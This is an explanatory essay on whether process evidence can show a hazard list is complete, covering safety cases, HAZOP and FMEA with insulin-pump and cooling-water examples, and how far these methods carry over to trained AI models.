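# Arguing from process that hazard identification is complete, and whether the argument holds for learned AI models

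## What a process-based argument for hazard completeness claims

Hazard identification is the part of safety engineering in which people find and list a system's hazards, before anyone works out how likely or severe each one is. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm when the surroundings are unfavourable. For example, an insulin pump is in a hazardous state when it delivers more insulin than its wearer needs. Whether she comes to harm depends on circumstances such as when she last ate, whether she is asleep, and whether somebody notices. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a wider definition, "potential source of harm", which would also include the insulin itself.

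Most later safety work starts from the list of hazards, so a hazard that nobody has listed gets no risk estimate, requirement or test. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) describes the usual order of work. Engineers describe the system and its intended environment, identify the hazards, estimate the risk of each, write safety requirements that reduce the risk, and assign those requirements to components. They record each hazard and its controls in a hazard log, which they revise as they learn more.

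In several industries the developer must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the British version to a 1970s committee. The committee observed that prescribing particular precautions encouraged people to comply without thinking, and that the rules were often out of date by the time they took effect. Safety cases later spread to offshore oil and gas, railways and defence.

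A safety case that deals with hazards one by one also needs a completeness claim, which is the claim that no significant hazard is missing from the list. Engineers can't confirm this by inspecting the list, so they point to how they made it, including the method they followed, the people who took part, the checklists they used and the records they kept. This is called process evidence, as distinct from evidence about the system itself.

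### Why a missing hazard leaves no trace

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) sketches part of a safety case for a hypothetical insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The next level lists five hazards to the patient: hypoglycaemia (blood sugar too low), hyperglycaemia (too high), electric shock, infection, and an allergic reaction to the pump's materials. Strictly, most of these are injuries, not states of the pump. The pump states appear one level down, where excess insulin is divided into excess during the steady background infusion, during a dose for a meal or a correction, and during priming. Each hazard has its own branch, which must end in evidence such as a test report or an analysis.

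Suppose the team had never thought of allergy. The case would have four branches instead of five, and if all four were excellent, a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. A hazard that the team listed but failed to deal with is much easier to spot. In Goal Structuring Notation, the diagram language Hawkins and colleagues used for their case, a small diamond under a claim shows that it still needs support, but the team can only add one to a claim it has written.

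Let *H* be the set of significant hazards that the pump actually has, and *L* the set of hazards on the team's list. The branches of the safety case show that every member of *L* is under control, but the top claim requires that every member of *H* is under control. The team therefore also needs *H* ⊆ *L*, which is the completeness claim. The test reports and analyses in the branches concern only members of *L*. They would be the same whether or not *H* contained a hazard missing from *L*, so they are not evidence for or against completeness.

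Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, attributes the difficulty of establishing *H* ⊆ *L* directly to the word "all". Assurance seems to require thinking of all the circumstances a system will meet and everything that could go wrong, but engineers have only finite resources to explore these potentially infinite spaces. No finite number of successful checks on listed hazards can prove the list complete, because a single overlooked hazard would refute the claim.

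An analyst can sometimes partly avoid this problem by dividing the possibilities so that nothing falls outside by definition. Hawkins and colleagues do this for the pump's meal and correction doses, which are either commanded by the patient or uncommanded, and they remark that one might call the division a tautology. The argument then depends on the definitions. Some pumps communicate over Bluetooth, and Hawkins and colleagues point out that the definition of "commanded" may leave unclear where an infusion belongs if an attacker triggered it over that link. Analysts can therefore use an exhaustive division and still never consider the attacker. The argument also depends on the other documents behind the case. If the design documentation does not match the pump that patients wear, even a flawless search of it may miss important hazards.

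### The argument in steps

With direct proof out of reach, the argument from process runs like this:

1. If a significant hazard had been missing, a sound process of this kind would probably have found it.
2. The process that the team followed was sound.
3. So, probably, no significant hazard is missing.

People reason this way when they search a drawer carefully, do not find the key, and conclude that it is not there. The strength of that conclusion depends on how likely the search was to find the key if it was there, given the searcher, the light and the clutter, and on whether the key could have been in another drawer.

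The argument is inductive, so its premises can be true and its conclusion false. It is easy to overestimate how probable the premises make the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that a sound process has a 95 per cent chance of finding each significant hazard, independently of the others. For a pump with five significant hazards, the chance that it finds all of them is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. For a system with twenty, it is about 36 per cent. A process can therefore find nearly all hazards on average and still be more likely than not to miss at least one. The completeness claim is that the process has almost certainly found every hazard, so a high detection rate alone does not establish it.

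Rushby gives an explicit version of the argument, using an example from the community standard for Goal Structuring Notation about an unnamed control system with three hazards. The claim is "The only system hazards are H1, H2, and H3". The evidence is a description of the team's hazard analysis. The justification is a placeholder for a discussion of why people believe that the method identifies all hazards. Premise 1 belongs in that placeholder, and it is the hard part to fill in. Rushby also notes that the example does not consider combinations of hazards, so a list of every individual hazard could still miss two conditions that are dangerous only together.

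### What the detection premise rests on

The claim that a sound process finds hazards is empirical. It depends on how often similar processes, applied to similar systems, have found the hazards that were present. If a firm has analysed many insulin pumps with the same method, and years of use have revealed few hazards missing from its lists, the firm has a reason to trust its next list. That reason is weaker if nobody has kept count of missed hazards or if the next device is unlike the earlier ones, however carefully the team works.

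Even a good record is hard to interpret, because analysts learn of a missed hazard only when it causes an accident or a near miss, or when somebody else finds it. A device can have an unlisted hazard for years without any effect on the record if the hazard arises only in rare environments.

Commercial aviation's safety record is evidence that developers build software to its specification, but it gives little information on whether the specification covers everything it should. Rushby wrote in 2015 that modern airplanes were extraordinarily safe and that investigators had traced no serious airplane incident to faulty software. Developers build this software under a set of guidelines known as DO-178C. He adds that investigators had traced some incidents to faulty requirements for systems implemented in software, which those guidelines don't cover. Software that meets its requirements can still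 be dangerous if nobody foresaw a hazard and wrote a requirement against it.

Rushby's second reservation is that guidelines of this kind codify experience with earlier systems and methods, and may not anticipate the novel hazards of new ones. When the kind of system changes, it becomes unclear whether the historical record is still relevant. The premise may still be true, but it needs new backing.

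### Safety arguments and confidence arguments

Hawkins and colleagues propose splitting a safety case into two arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how its design or operation reduces the risk from each hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons to trust the safety argument, so a process-based argument for hazard completeness would belong there. Hawkins and colleagues say that when the two are mixed, the case tends to ramble because writers include anything that might bear on safety, and weak points become hard to see.

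The two halves join at marked places that the authors call assurance claim points. Each point attaches to an inference (such as that controlling all the hazards makes the pump safe), an item of evidence (such as a stress test offered in support of a claim), or context, meaning the background information that a step takes for granted. The pump's hazard list is context, and the confidence argument at that point must show that "the list of credible hazards is complete and correct". The authors warn that leaving out a hazard might invalidate the safety claim.

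At each such point the confidence argument gives grounds for believing the assertion, identifies the remaining gaps in knowledge, called assurance deficits, and shows that those gaps are tolerable. To do this, the writer may argue that contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or that the rest of the case would be little affected if it did. The worked example uses both arguments to address the possibility that the word processor corrupted the pump's design document. Nobody has reported such faults in the tool, and testing the pump as built would reveal an error in the document anyway.

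For the hazard list, it is mostly not possible to argue that the top claim is insensitive to gaps. A single missing hazard can defeat the top claim, and tests designed around the listed hazards may miss it. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on showing that a missing hazard is unlikely, which is again the argument from process. The team must also identify the gaps in its knowledge, and that list may be incomplete too. Hawkins and colleagues ask only that people identify deficits "as completely as practicable", and no more seems possible.

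The worked examples do little to argue that the hazard list is complete. Hawkins and colleagues trace the design document down to its software and version number, but give the completeness of the hazard list two sentences. Habli and colleagues, in an example about a missile, assume that the team has correctly identified all hazardous failures, and say that a fully developed case would have to argue for this. The control-system example that Rushby borrowed puts "All hazards have been identified" in an oval at the side, the symbol for an assumption. These are short illustrations, not finished cases, but a claim put in a side oval is easily left unargued. Rushby, who keeps the hazard list among the premises of the main argument, remarks that an assumption is logically no different from any other premise. Moving the completeness claim into a separate confidence argument may make it easier to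 examine, but the top claim depends on it just as much.

### Process evidence and product evidence

Much of the confidence argument rests on process evidence, and engineers have long disputed how much such evidence can show. The dispute is best developed for software reliability. For the most critical aircraft software, the target corresponds to one failure in 10⁹ flying hours. Habli and colleagues report that statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates of only 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour, and they cite an estimate by Butler and Finelli that testing for a rate below 10⁻⁹ would take 114,155 years. Many standards therefore require a demanding development process instead and treat compliance with it as grounds for confidence.

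Habli and colleagues see a "large inductive gap" between a good process and a good product. They quote the safety engineer Felix Redmill, who wrote that even good development processes, carefully followed, do not necessarily achieve their target integrity level. They also quote John McDermid, who found that the evidence did not support the assumption that the processes for higher integrity levels yield software with lower failure rates, though he said his assessment was not conclusive. Habli and colleagues propose that product evidence, such as test results and analyses of the software itself, should support the claim about safety, and that process evidence should show why the product evidence is trustworthy. For example, process evidence could show that the testing team was independent of the designers, and that the tests covered every safety requirement and ran on the final code.

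Hazard completeness resembles their problem in that people argue from process because they cannot demonstrate the result directly, but the remedy carries over only in part. Some product evidence does bear on completeness. If engineers run the pump in a simulated body for months and see no harmful state that is not on the list, that is some evidence that the list is complete, and so is trouble-free service. But there is usually little such evidence before release, and a test finds an unlisted hazard only when it happens to create the right conditions and someone recognises what they are seeing. Process evidence can show that the list is the honest output of a real analysis by qualified people. Whether the list contains every hazard is a separate question. Hawkins and colleagues similarly distinguish the trustworthiness of evidence from its appropriateness, and note that trustworthiness is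 usually easier to argue.

### Putting a number on confidence

Some published techniques try to calculate how confident we can be in a safety argument's conclusion from the confidence people place in the argument's parts. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve of them. Five use Bayesian networks, which link variables by conditional probabilities. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, which separate disbelief from lack of evidence, and one takes weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the example given by each technique's proposers, then altered it to see whether the answer stayed believable. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Two others had no worked example, and the last one's example did not suit the test.

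In one test, Graydon and Holloway varied only the confidence that the hazard list is complete. In the original example, that confidence was 85 per cent and contributed to 89.46 per cent confidence that the system is safe. Raising confidence in completeness to 99.9 per cent gave about 90 per cent confidence in safety, and cutting it to 0.1 per cent gave about 86 per cent. Someone with almost no confidence in the hazard analysis should not be 86 per cent sure that the system is safe, so the technique gives too little weight to hazard completeness, on which the whole case depends.

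The number of hazards is partly the analyst's choice, because one hazardous state can be split into several, or several merged into one, without changing the system or the evidence. In another test, Graydon and Holloway merged nineteen hazards in an example into one. The calculated support for the safety claim fell from 0.765 to 0.079, and the verdict changed from acceptable to unacceptable. The problem isn't limited to these formulas. Any statement of the form "the method found 80 per cent of the hazards", including the illustrative 95 per cent above, depends on how somebody chose to count them.

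Graydon and Holloway also tested a set of questions meant to show whether a hazard log is trustworthy. The questions cover whether the verifier is a different person from the compiler, whether a named manager can confirm that independence, and whether there are attendance records and information on competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers whom everyone knows to be hopelessly incompetent. The engineers work independently, a manager has documented this, they attended the sessions, and there is ample information showing that they are incompetent. Their log can still score as highly trustworthy. The example is exaggerated, but it is a common mistake to treat records that a process took place as evidence that it was done well.

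The two reviewers do not say that the underlying probability theories are wrong. They accept that a technique may fail on extreme inputs and do well on ordinary ones, but answer that it would take experiments or historical studies to show this. Only two of the twelve proposals came with any empirical assessment: an experiment with 31 Master's students, and a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate. The reviewers' most damaging observation for completeness is that industries have baseline failure rates for many physical components but generally lack comparable data on how well safety techniques work, which is the data the detection premise needs.

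### When the system is trained

A process-based argument is easier to make for the pump because people designed it, so the design intent of each part (what it is meant to do) is stated somewhere. Hazard identification methods such as HAZOP, FMEA and STPA each work through some written account of the system.

A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a current chatbot, is a trained AI model that can do many tasks its developers did not individually specify. Developers choose a network structure, a large body of data and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the network's numerical parameters until its outputs score well. Further rounds of training shape the model's manner and discourage some kinds of answer. The developers do not specify what each parameter or group of parameters is for, and they generally do not know.

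*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a sample system specification for a safety case. It lists a network with a trillion parameters, training on web text with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and fine-tuning with human feedback to make the model "helpful, harmless, and honest". This describes quite precisely how the model was made, but it doesn't state what any individual function is for, as "this function delivers the dose that the patient requests" would. The closest it comes to stating design intent is "helpful, harmless, and honest", which applies to the model as a whole.

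Learned AI models have open-ended uses as well as internals that are hard to understand. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess each risk scenario when many people can use a system for whatever they like, and suggest that developers may have to restrict some safety cases to particular applications. They insist that a safety case must be about outcomes, and that "we tested it with the best techniques" is not an outcome. In their own illustrative sketch, though, the evidence for the list of risks is process evidence: a report on methodology, risk categories and external verification. It is hard to see what other evidence they could have used.

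It is also less clear what the list should contain. Feakins and colleagues write that nobody has yet settled which hazardous events developers should identify for the most capable general-purpose models. For example, they ask whether a model learning a goal its developers did not intend counts as a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides. The completeness claim covers "significant" hazards, so two teams with different thresholds for significance could both claim a complete list and mean different things.

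Feakins and colleagues nonetheless think that much conventional safety practice can carry over. They object that many proposed safety cases for AI base the claim that a model is safe on its developer having looked for problems at release and found none, without explaining earlier choices of data and training methods. That reasoning has the same form as the three-step argument above, except that the search covers only the finished model, and it depends on the same premise about how likely the search was to succeed.

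For a pump or for a language model, three questions settle how much a particular support for completeness is worth:

1. Relative to what system description does it give coverage? A method can be exhaustive only over something written down: a drawing, a parts list, a diagram. Working through every line of the pump's design documentation gives no cover for what the documentation leaves out, such as a patient's own alterations.
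2. What has anyone measured about its success? The useful measurements compare what people found with what was there to find, or at least with what other people found in the same system. That a method is old, widespread or required is a much weaker reason to believe that it finds hazards.
3. Do its conditions hold for a learned model? A support may depend on stated design intent, on separable components, on past incidents with similar systems, or on a system that stays the same after release. Where a trained model lacks one of these, the record that the support earned elsewhere may not transfer.

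## HAZOP: guidewords applied to a written design

When people in the chemical industry call a hazard analysis systematic, they usually mean a HAZOP (hazard and operability study). Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the method in the 1960s. Primatech, an American consultancy that sells HAZOP training and software, calls it the most commonly used method of process hazard analysis in the world. A small team goes through a plant's drawings section by section and asks how events in each could differ from what the designers intended. The method appeals to people who want to claim completeness because the team can count its questions and show that it asked them all.

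### How a study runs

The team works mainly from the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the plant's vessels, pipes, valves and instruments and how they connect. Before the first meeting, the leader divides this diagram into nodes, usually one for each major vessel and one for each pipe section. There is no single correct division, and Primatech expects different divisions to give equivalent results, but adds that nobody has proved this empirically.

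For each node, the team states the design intent and breaks it into parameters such as flow, pressure, temperature and composition. It then combines each parameter with a short list of guidewords. NO with "flow" gives "no flow", and MORE with "pressure" gives "high pressure". Each combination suggests a deviation, a way the node could depart from its intent. The team looks for causes of the deviation, works out the consequences of each cause, and lists the existing safeguards. If those look inadequate, it recommends a change. Somebody records all of this in a worksheet, one row per cause.

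According to Primatech, a HAZOP team usually has three to eight people, including designers, operators and maintenance staff, and a session typically lasts three to six hours. A small, simple node takes about two hours, and a large, complex one four to six hours or sometimes more.

### One node: a cooling-water line

Suppose a pipe carries cooling water from a site's supply main to a condenser, where it turns methanol vapour from a still back into liquid. The design intent is to deliver 20 cubic metres an hour of clean, treated water at 25 °C whenever the still is hot. For the parameter "flow", a team might write the following.

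| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | What could follow | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO | No flow | The supply pump stops | Methanol vapour passes through the condenser and escapes by the vent | Low-flow alarm; a trip that shuts off heat to the still |
| MORE | Too much flow | The control valve sticks open | The condenser runs too cold, and a product that freezes easily blocks it | Temperature alarm |
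| LESS | Too little flow | Silt clogs the strainer | Some vapour stays uncondensed | Low-flow alarm; regular cleaning |
| AS WELL AS | Water and something else | A condenser tube corrodes through | Methanol leaks into the water and travels to the cooling tower | Water pressure kept above methanol pressure |
| PART OF | Water without its treatment chemical | The dosing pump runs dry | The pipe corrodes over months | Weekly water sample |
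| REVERSE | Flow back into the main | The main loses pressure | Warm water reaches other equipment | Check valve |
| OTHER THAN | A different fluid | A fitter connects the pipe to the hot-water supply | The condenser stops condensing | Check before start-up |

Some combinations need interpretation, such as "as well as flow", which means little until somebody asks what else could happen while the water is flowing. Others, such as "no temperature", have no sensible meaning.

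The analysis depends on what the team writes in the rows, and a team can identify a hazard but underrate it. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes how researchers from Denmark's Risø laboratory and engineers from the firm Grindsted Products analysed a unit that separated methanol from urethane. The team recognised that urethane could freeze in the condenser and block it, but judged this not to be serious because it expected the condenser's water to stay above the freezing point and a burst disc to relieve any pressure. When the plant started up, the water was sometimes colder than expected and blockages were more frequent than the team had thought.

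In the same plant, fitters had installed a mixing valve for hot and cold water the wrong way round. As a result, one condenser could receive only cold water, and cold water could also enter the hot-water system and upset neighbouring units. Several engineers examined the valve several times before anyone noticed the mistake, because the installation "looked correct".

### What 840 filled cells establish

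Suppose a plant has 20 nodes, and the team considers 6 parameters at each with the 7 guidewords. That makes 20 × 6 × 7 = 840 combinations, which we can picture as the cells of a large table. The coverage argument is then:

1. Any deviation from the stated intent, at one of the 20 nodes and on one of the 6 parameters, falls under at least one of the 7 guidewords.
2. The team considered all 840 combinations.
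3. So the team considered every kind of deviation from the stated intent, for those nodes and those parameters.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. If something is not as intended, there is none of it, too much, too little, something extra, and so on, and the guideword OTHER THAN covers whatever remains. Primatech says that the guidewords can generate any conceivable deviation from design intent. Taylor and colleagues make the more careful claim that HAZOP is "internally complete" with respect to starting points, within a model of the plant that consists of its energy and mass balances and the properties of its substances.

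J. R. Taylor, who led the Danish analysis, argued in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (1981) that an analyst should know which types of hazard he has found and which remain uninvestigated. A HAZOP table partly meets this requirement, because an analyst can see an empty cell but not an idea he forgot.

The conclusion is about deviations, but the completeness claim is about hazards, so the team needs two further premises. Every significant hazard must arise through a deviation from the stated intent at a listed node and on a listed parameter, and the team must have thought of every cause and consequence that matters within each cell. Neither follows from the 840. Baybutt (2003), in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, notes that the method gives a team the opportunity to apply what it knows but does not itself identify the failure mechanisms.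 If nobody on the team knows that a certain pair of chemicals reacts, the team will fill in the cell for "other than composition" without listing the reaction.

Teams also may not have time to fill every cell thoroughly. At two hours for a small node, a team has just under three minutes for each of the node's 42 cells to find causes, trace consequences and check safeguards. In practice teams drop the meaningless combinations and work from a shorter standard set. The studies MacGregor examined in *Results Matter* used 15 standard deviations, which would come to 300 cells for this plant. A shorter set may be sensible, but somebody then has to decide which 540 combinations to leave out, and the coverage argument covers those only if there is a reason for each omission.

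### What falls outside the table

HAZOP takes the design intent as given, so a mistake in the intent produces no deviation. If the designers specified a temperature at which the product slowly decomposes, running at that temperature matches the intent. An intent that is too narrow has a similar effect. Crawley, Grant and Green, in *Can We Identify Potential Major Hazards?*, compare two statements of the purpose of a car's hydraulic brake line. If the purpose is to carry high-pressure fluid from the master cylinder to the brakes, the analysis leads towards a fully duplicated system. If the purpose is to stop the car in a controlled manner, it leads to a diagonal arrangement, in which each circuit works one front wheel and the opposite rear wheel. Only the second statement covers the car's behaviour on the road. Primatech reports that HAZOP teams often skip defining the intent and pick parameters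 from a checklist instead, which it expects to result in missed scenarios.

Dividing a plant into nodes also makes it harder to see hazards that involve several of them. Each of the 840 cells covers one deviation. There are 840 × 839 ÷ 2 = 352,380 pairs, too many for any team to go through, and some accidents need three or more things to go wrong. Baybutt explains that teams find sequences of several failures harder to imagine and are more inclined to dismiss them as too unlikely. A common partial remedy is a "global node" for the whole plant, where the team considers events such as floods and power cuts. MacGregor found that teams tended to assume they had covered a power failure because they had considered the failure of each pump and valve. But a power failure stops several pumps at once, and a loss of compressed air can move many valves together.

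Crawley and colleagues estimate from experience that HAZOP tends to find faults that would occur about once in 10 to 100 years, while major hazards tend to be rarer than once in 100 years. They don't say how they arrived at these figures, and they were presenting a rival method of their own.

The third gap is in operating modes. Most studies concentrate on normal running, but a plant can also be dangerous during startup, shutdown or repair. The Process Improvement Institute, another consultancy, says that 70 to 80 per cent of major accidents occur during non-routine operation, and that when its own studies have missed a scenario, the usual reason is that the client did not want those modes analysed. This is a firm's account of its own work, but it fits what happened at the Danish unit. That plant worked in batches, so it had no single normal state. The HAZOP team did not yet have the operating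 procedures and did not consider that a valve might stay open from the previous step.

Finally, Taylor and colleagues note that drawings omit some components, such as drain valves. MacGregor describes a HAZOP of an oil-refinery unit in which whole items of equipment, including steam turbines and chemical injection packages, were outside the nodes. A later review of those items produced 29 recommendations.

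### What people have measured

A team that fills in its table properly still needs evidence that completed tables find hazards. One way to look for it is to check whether earlier analyses foresaw accidents that later happened. Baybutt's paper gives ten reasons why an analysis may miss an accident, including that the team judged the scenario not credible, that the team was tired, and that the failure mechanism was still undiscovered, but it doesn't count accidents. Baybutt worked for Primatech and was writing partly about litigation, where lawyers argue that a good analysis would have predicted the accident. He replies that an accident doesn't automatically mean the analysis should have identified it. That is fair, but it also means that accidents give his readers little help in judging how good analyses are.

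Kaszniak's *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009) draws on investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board. MacGregor summarises its data as 21 major incidents with 39 deaths and 282 injuries, and says that the most frequent contributing factor was a failure to identify credible causes during the hazard analysis. *Process Hazard Scenario Completeness as a Key Result Indicator for HAZOP Study* (Mukharror, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) cites a dissertation that linked incomplete scenarios to 52.5 per cent of incidents. That figure includes cases where nobody had done a hazard analysis, so it is weaker evidence about HAZOP than it seems.

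Accident records can show that missed hazards matter, but they cannot give a detection rate. If a team finds a hazard and the company removes it, no accident follows and nobody investigates. A sample of accidents therefore consists largely of the method's failures. Estimating a rate requires comparing the team's list of hazards with a fuller list for the same plant.

Taylor and colleagues did this in 1982. After the HAZOP they went through the operating procedure step by step, asking what would happen if the operator acted too early, too late, on the wrong object and so on. Then they used a structured list of accident phenomena, and finally inspected the plant during commissioning. They counted about 200 significant hazard sources that someone could have identified from the diagrams. HAZOP had found 35 per cent of them. Adding the analysis of operator actions brought the total to 99 per cent.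 Commissioning revealed about twenty more that no diagram would have shown. (Mukharror and colleagues quote 22 per cent for this study, which does not match the 35 per cent in the report itself.)

The 35 per cent is not as bad as it looks, because the HAZOP team did not have the operating procedures and the plant depended on them. The 99 per cent is probably too high, because it assumes that all the hazards had been found by the time the plant started. Taylor and colleagues say that only several years of operation could really test the analysis.

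MacGregor compared HAZOP with Process Flow Failure Modes, a method he favours. In this method, the leader follows the flow through the plant before the meeting and lists what happens when each component fails or an operator makes an error. MacGregor took three completed HAZOPs from the oil and gas industry, with different leaders, teams and sites, and analysed the same drawings without looking at the HAZOP worksheets.

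| Facility | Causes listed by HAZOP | Causes listed by MacGregor's method |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-oil upgrade | 62 | 93 |
| Natural gas well | 72 | 119 |
| Delayed coking unit | 688 | 1,470 |
| Total | 822 | 1,682 |

HAZOP listed about half as many causes as MacGregor's method. He was comparing other people's work with his own, and nobody independent judged which causes were real or important. For the coking unit, 1,024 causes appeared only in his list and 95 only in HAZOP's. He makes less of the 95, but if they are genuine, his longer list was incomplete too.

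Mukharror and colleagues propose scenario completeness as a routine measure of a HAZOP's quality. They gave the same drawing of a separator, a vessel that splits a well's output into gas, oil and water, to eight teams whose leaders had between 4 and 19 years of experience. Three other specialists, starting from a table in an American Petroleum Institute standard, agreed on 54 valid scenarios. A team's completeness score is the percentage of those scenarios that it recorded. The teams recorded between 13 and 19, or 24.1 to 35.2 per cent, with a mean of 29.2 per cent.

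These percentages depend on how the specialists counted. They list the accidental closing of one valve near the water pump under overpressure, liquid overflow and corrosion, so a team that recorded it once might get credit for only one of the three. Graydon and Holloway exposed the same problem when they merged nineteen hazards into one. It is harder for the counting method to explain which scenarios the teams missed. All eight teams recorded overpressure from a blocked outlet, but none recorded any of the scenarios about temperature, corrosion or erosion. Of the 18 combinations of scenario and deviation that applied to the vessel, eight appeared in nobody's worksheet, and those eight contain 18 of the 54 scenarios. Temperature is on practically every list of HAZOP parameters, so a table would have had cells for it. Either the teams did not work through those cells, or they did and found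 nothing they thought worth recording.

Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) reviewed some thirty years of attempts to improve on HAZOP and FMEA, which lists how components fail, in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*. They accept that both methods have been successful and are recognized worldwide. But they call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and state that existing methods do not guarantee completeness. The difficulties they list include the quality of human imagination, the coverage of different operating modes, and the repetitiveness of the work.

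Researchers have tried since the late 1980s to relieve the tedium by automating parts of the method, according to Pasman and Rogers in *HAZOP*. The developers of one system judged only 10 to 30 per cent of the scenarios it produced to be correct and useful. Developers of other systems claim much better results, but nobody has organised a trial in which the different tools analyse the same plants.

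The comparisons of lists use different measures, so averaging them into a typical detection rate would be wrong. But none of them comes close to supporting the premise that a HAZOP would probably have found any significant hazard that was present.

### A language-model assistant

To apply HAZOP to an assistant built on a language model, a team first needs something to divide into nodes. The network diagram shows a stack of similar layers that pass arrays of numbers to one another. The team could treat each layer as a node, since it has an inlet and an outlet like a vessel, but nobody has stated what each layer is for, so there is no intent from which its numbers could deviate.

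The team could instead treat the whole exchange as one node, with a user's message going in and an answer coming out. The parameters might be speed, length, language and content. Guidewords are easy to apply to the first three. For example, "more length" is a rambling answer and "no speed" is a frozen screen. But most of an assistant's serious hazards fall under "content".

Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a small child. NO prompts the team to consider the assistant giving no answer. PART OF suggests the single dose without the daily maximum, AS WELL AS suggests the right dose together with another patient's details, and REVERSE might suggest a claim that exceeding the maximum is safe. These prompts are useful, but OTHER THAN covers anything else that is neither what the designers wanted nor a fragment or reversal of it. That includes a wrong dose in confident wording, an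 invented medical guideline, abuse, advice to put off calling a doctor, and a recipe for an explosive. These hazards have different causes and need different safeguards, but they all share one cell of the table.

The same guideword worked for the cooling-water line because the plant limits what "something else" can be. Only a handful of other fluids are on the site, and only some of them could get into that pipe, so a competent team can list them. A language model's answer has no such limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible answers of 100 pieces, and no drawing shows which of them the model might produce. A team could fill all 28 cells for one node, four parameters and seven guidewords in an afternoon and truthfully report full coverage of deviations from intent, but from the last cell the team would have learned only that the content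 might be wrong.

The team can split the crowded cell by replacing "content" with parameters such as factual accuracy, privacy, politeness, dangerous instructions, and influence on the user's decisions. The guidewords are then more useful. "Privacy, PART OF" might lead someone to think of an answer that removes a patient's name and leaves her address. But the new parameters are already a list of kinds of hazard, and the team had to get it from somewhere else, such as past incidents or its own imagination. If nobody thinks of influence on users, applying the guidewords won't add it to the list. The coverage argument still holds for the chosen parameters, but it doesn't show that the list of parameters is complete, and showing that is most of the original problem.

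Stating the intent is no easier. For many requests, people disagree about which answer is "helpful, harmless, and honest", the aim in Buhl and colleagues' sample specification. The right answer can also depend on facts outside the node, such as whether a message comes from a pharmacology student or a poisoner, whereas the right flow is 20 cubic metres an hour whoever is using the water. And sometimes the assistant does exactly what its designers intended, for instance by writing a clear and courteous letter, but the user is a fraudster, so there is no deviation to find with a guideword.

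### Where the method still works

Much of an assistant is ordinary software, and for those parts the design intent is known. Suppose the assistant can make payments. The designers intend the link to the bank to send one request, for the amount that the user confirmed, to the payee she named. NO gives a request that never arrives, MORE a duplicate payment, PART OF a request with the reference missing, REVERSE a refund, and OTHER THAN a payment to somebody else. An engineer can look for the causes of each deviation and build safeguards, such as a confirmation screen that the model cannot alter. She can protect the link against a request with the wrong payee without knowing why the model might produce one.

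HAZOP has long had versions for this sort of work. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, list software, procedure and human HAZOP beside the original process version. These versions don't guarantee completeness for software either. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP and tools of its generation rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete for tightly coupled, computer-intensive systems. Two pieces of software can each meet their stated intent and still be dangerous together, which is a long-standing problem with examining a design node by node.

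Narrow vision systems are the other favourable case. For a program that estimates distances from a pair of cameras, designers can state the task in a sentence, and physics limits how a scene can make it hard. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied HAZOP to such systems in *CV-HAZOP* (2015), where CV stands for computer vision. Their nodes were the stages through which visual information passes: the light sources, the medium such as air or fog, the objects, the camera, and the algorithm. They applied guidewords to each node's parameters and produced a public checklist of more than 900 hazards, such as too much light or a reflecting surface. They then checked which of the hazards occurred in two popular sets of test images, and ran six stereo-vision programs on those images. The programs did clearly worse on the parts of the images that contained listed hazards than they did on average.

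Most of these nodes describe the scene and the camera, so the same analysis can apply to both hand-written and trained vision programs. Some of the same researchers followed this analysis in 2018 with WildDash, a benchmark of road scenes that measures how much visual hazards such as blur or overexposure each reduce a program's score. For a trained program, the list still has a gap at the last node. A network may have learned to recognise cows partly by the grass around them, and could then miss a cow on a beach even when nothing is wrong with the light, the air or the camera.

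## FMEA: listing the ways each component can fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a system's parts, whereas HAZOP starts from what the designers intend. The team lists the components and the specific ways each can fail, then works out how each failure would affect the whole system. Aerospace and car makers use the method widely, and hospitals took it up in the early 1990s. Because a parts list is finite, the method appeals to people who need to claim completeness.

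### One row for an insulin pump

*Risk-Based Fault Detection Using Bayesian Networks* (Tarcsay, Bárkányi and colleagues, 2024) describes FMEA as a bottom-up procedure. Analysts break the system into subsystems and then smaller parts, find failure modes at the lowest level, and follow the effect of each one upward. A design FMEA does this for the parts of a product, and a process FMEA for the steps of a procedure, such as giving a patient a drug.

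For a hospital infusion pump, *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* names the main parts as a microcomputer, the pumping mechanism, a set of sensors, an alarm, and the input and display devices. An insulin pump that a patient wears also needs a battery, a reservoir and a tube. The ways in which such pumps fail are familiar. According to *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, they can lose power, break down mechanically or electronically, run out of the drug, or stop delivering because of a blocked tube, commonly one that kinked when the patient moved. For the tube, a team might write this row:

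| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part | Tube from the pump to the patient |
| Job | Carry insulin at the rate the pump delivers it |
| Failure mode | Blocked |
| Cause | The patient rolls over in her sleep and kinks it |
| Effect on the pump | Pressure builds up and no insulin gets through |
| Effect on the patient | Her blood sugar rises, and after some hours she may need hospital care |
| Existing control | A pressure sensor and a blockage alarm |
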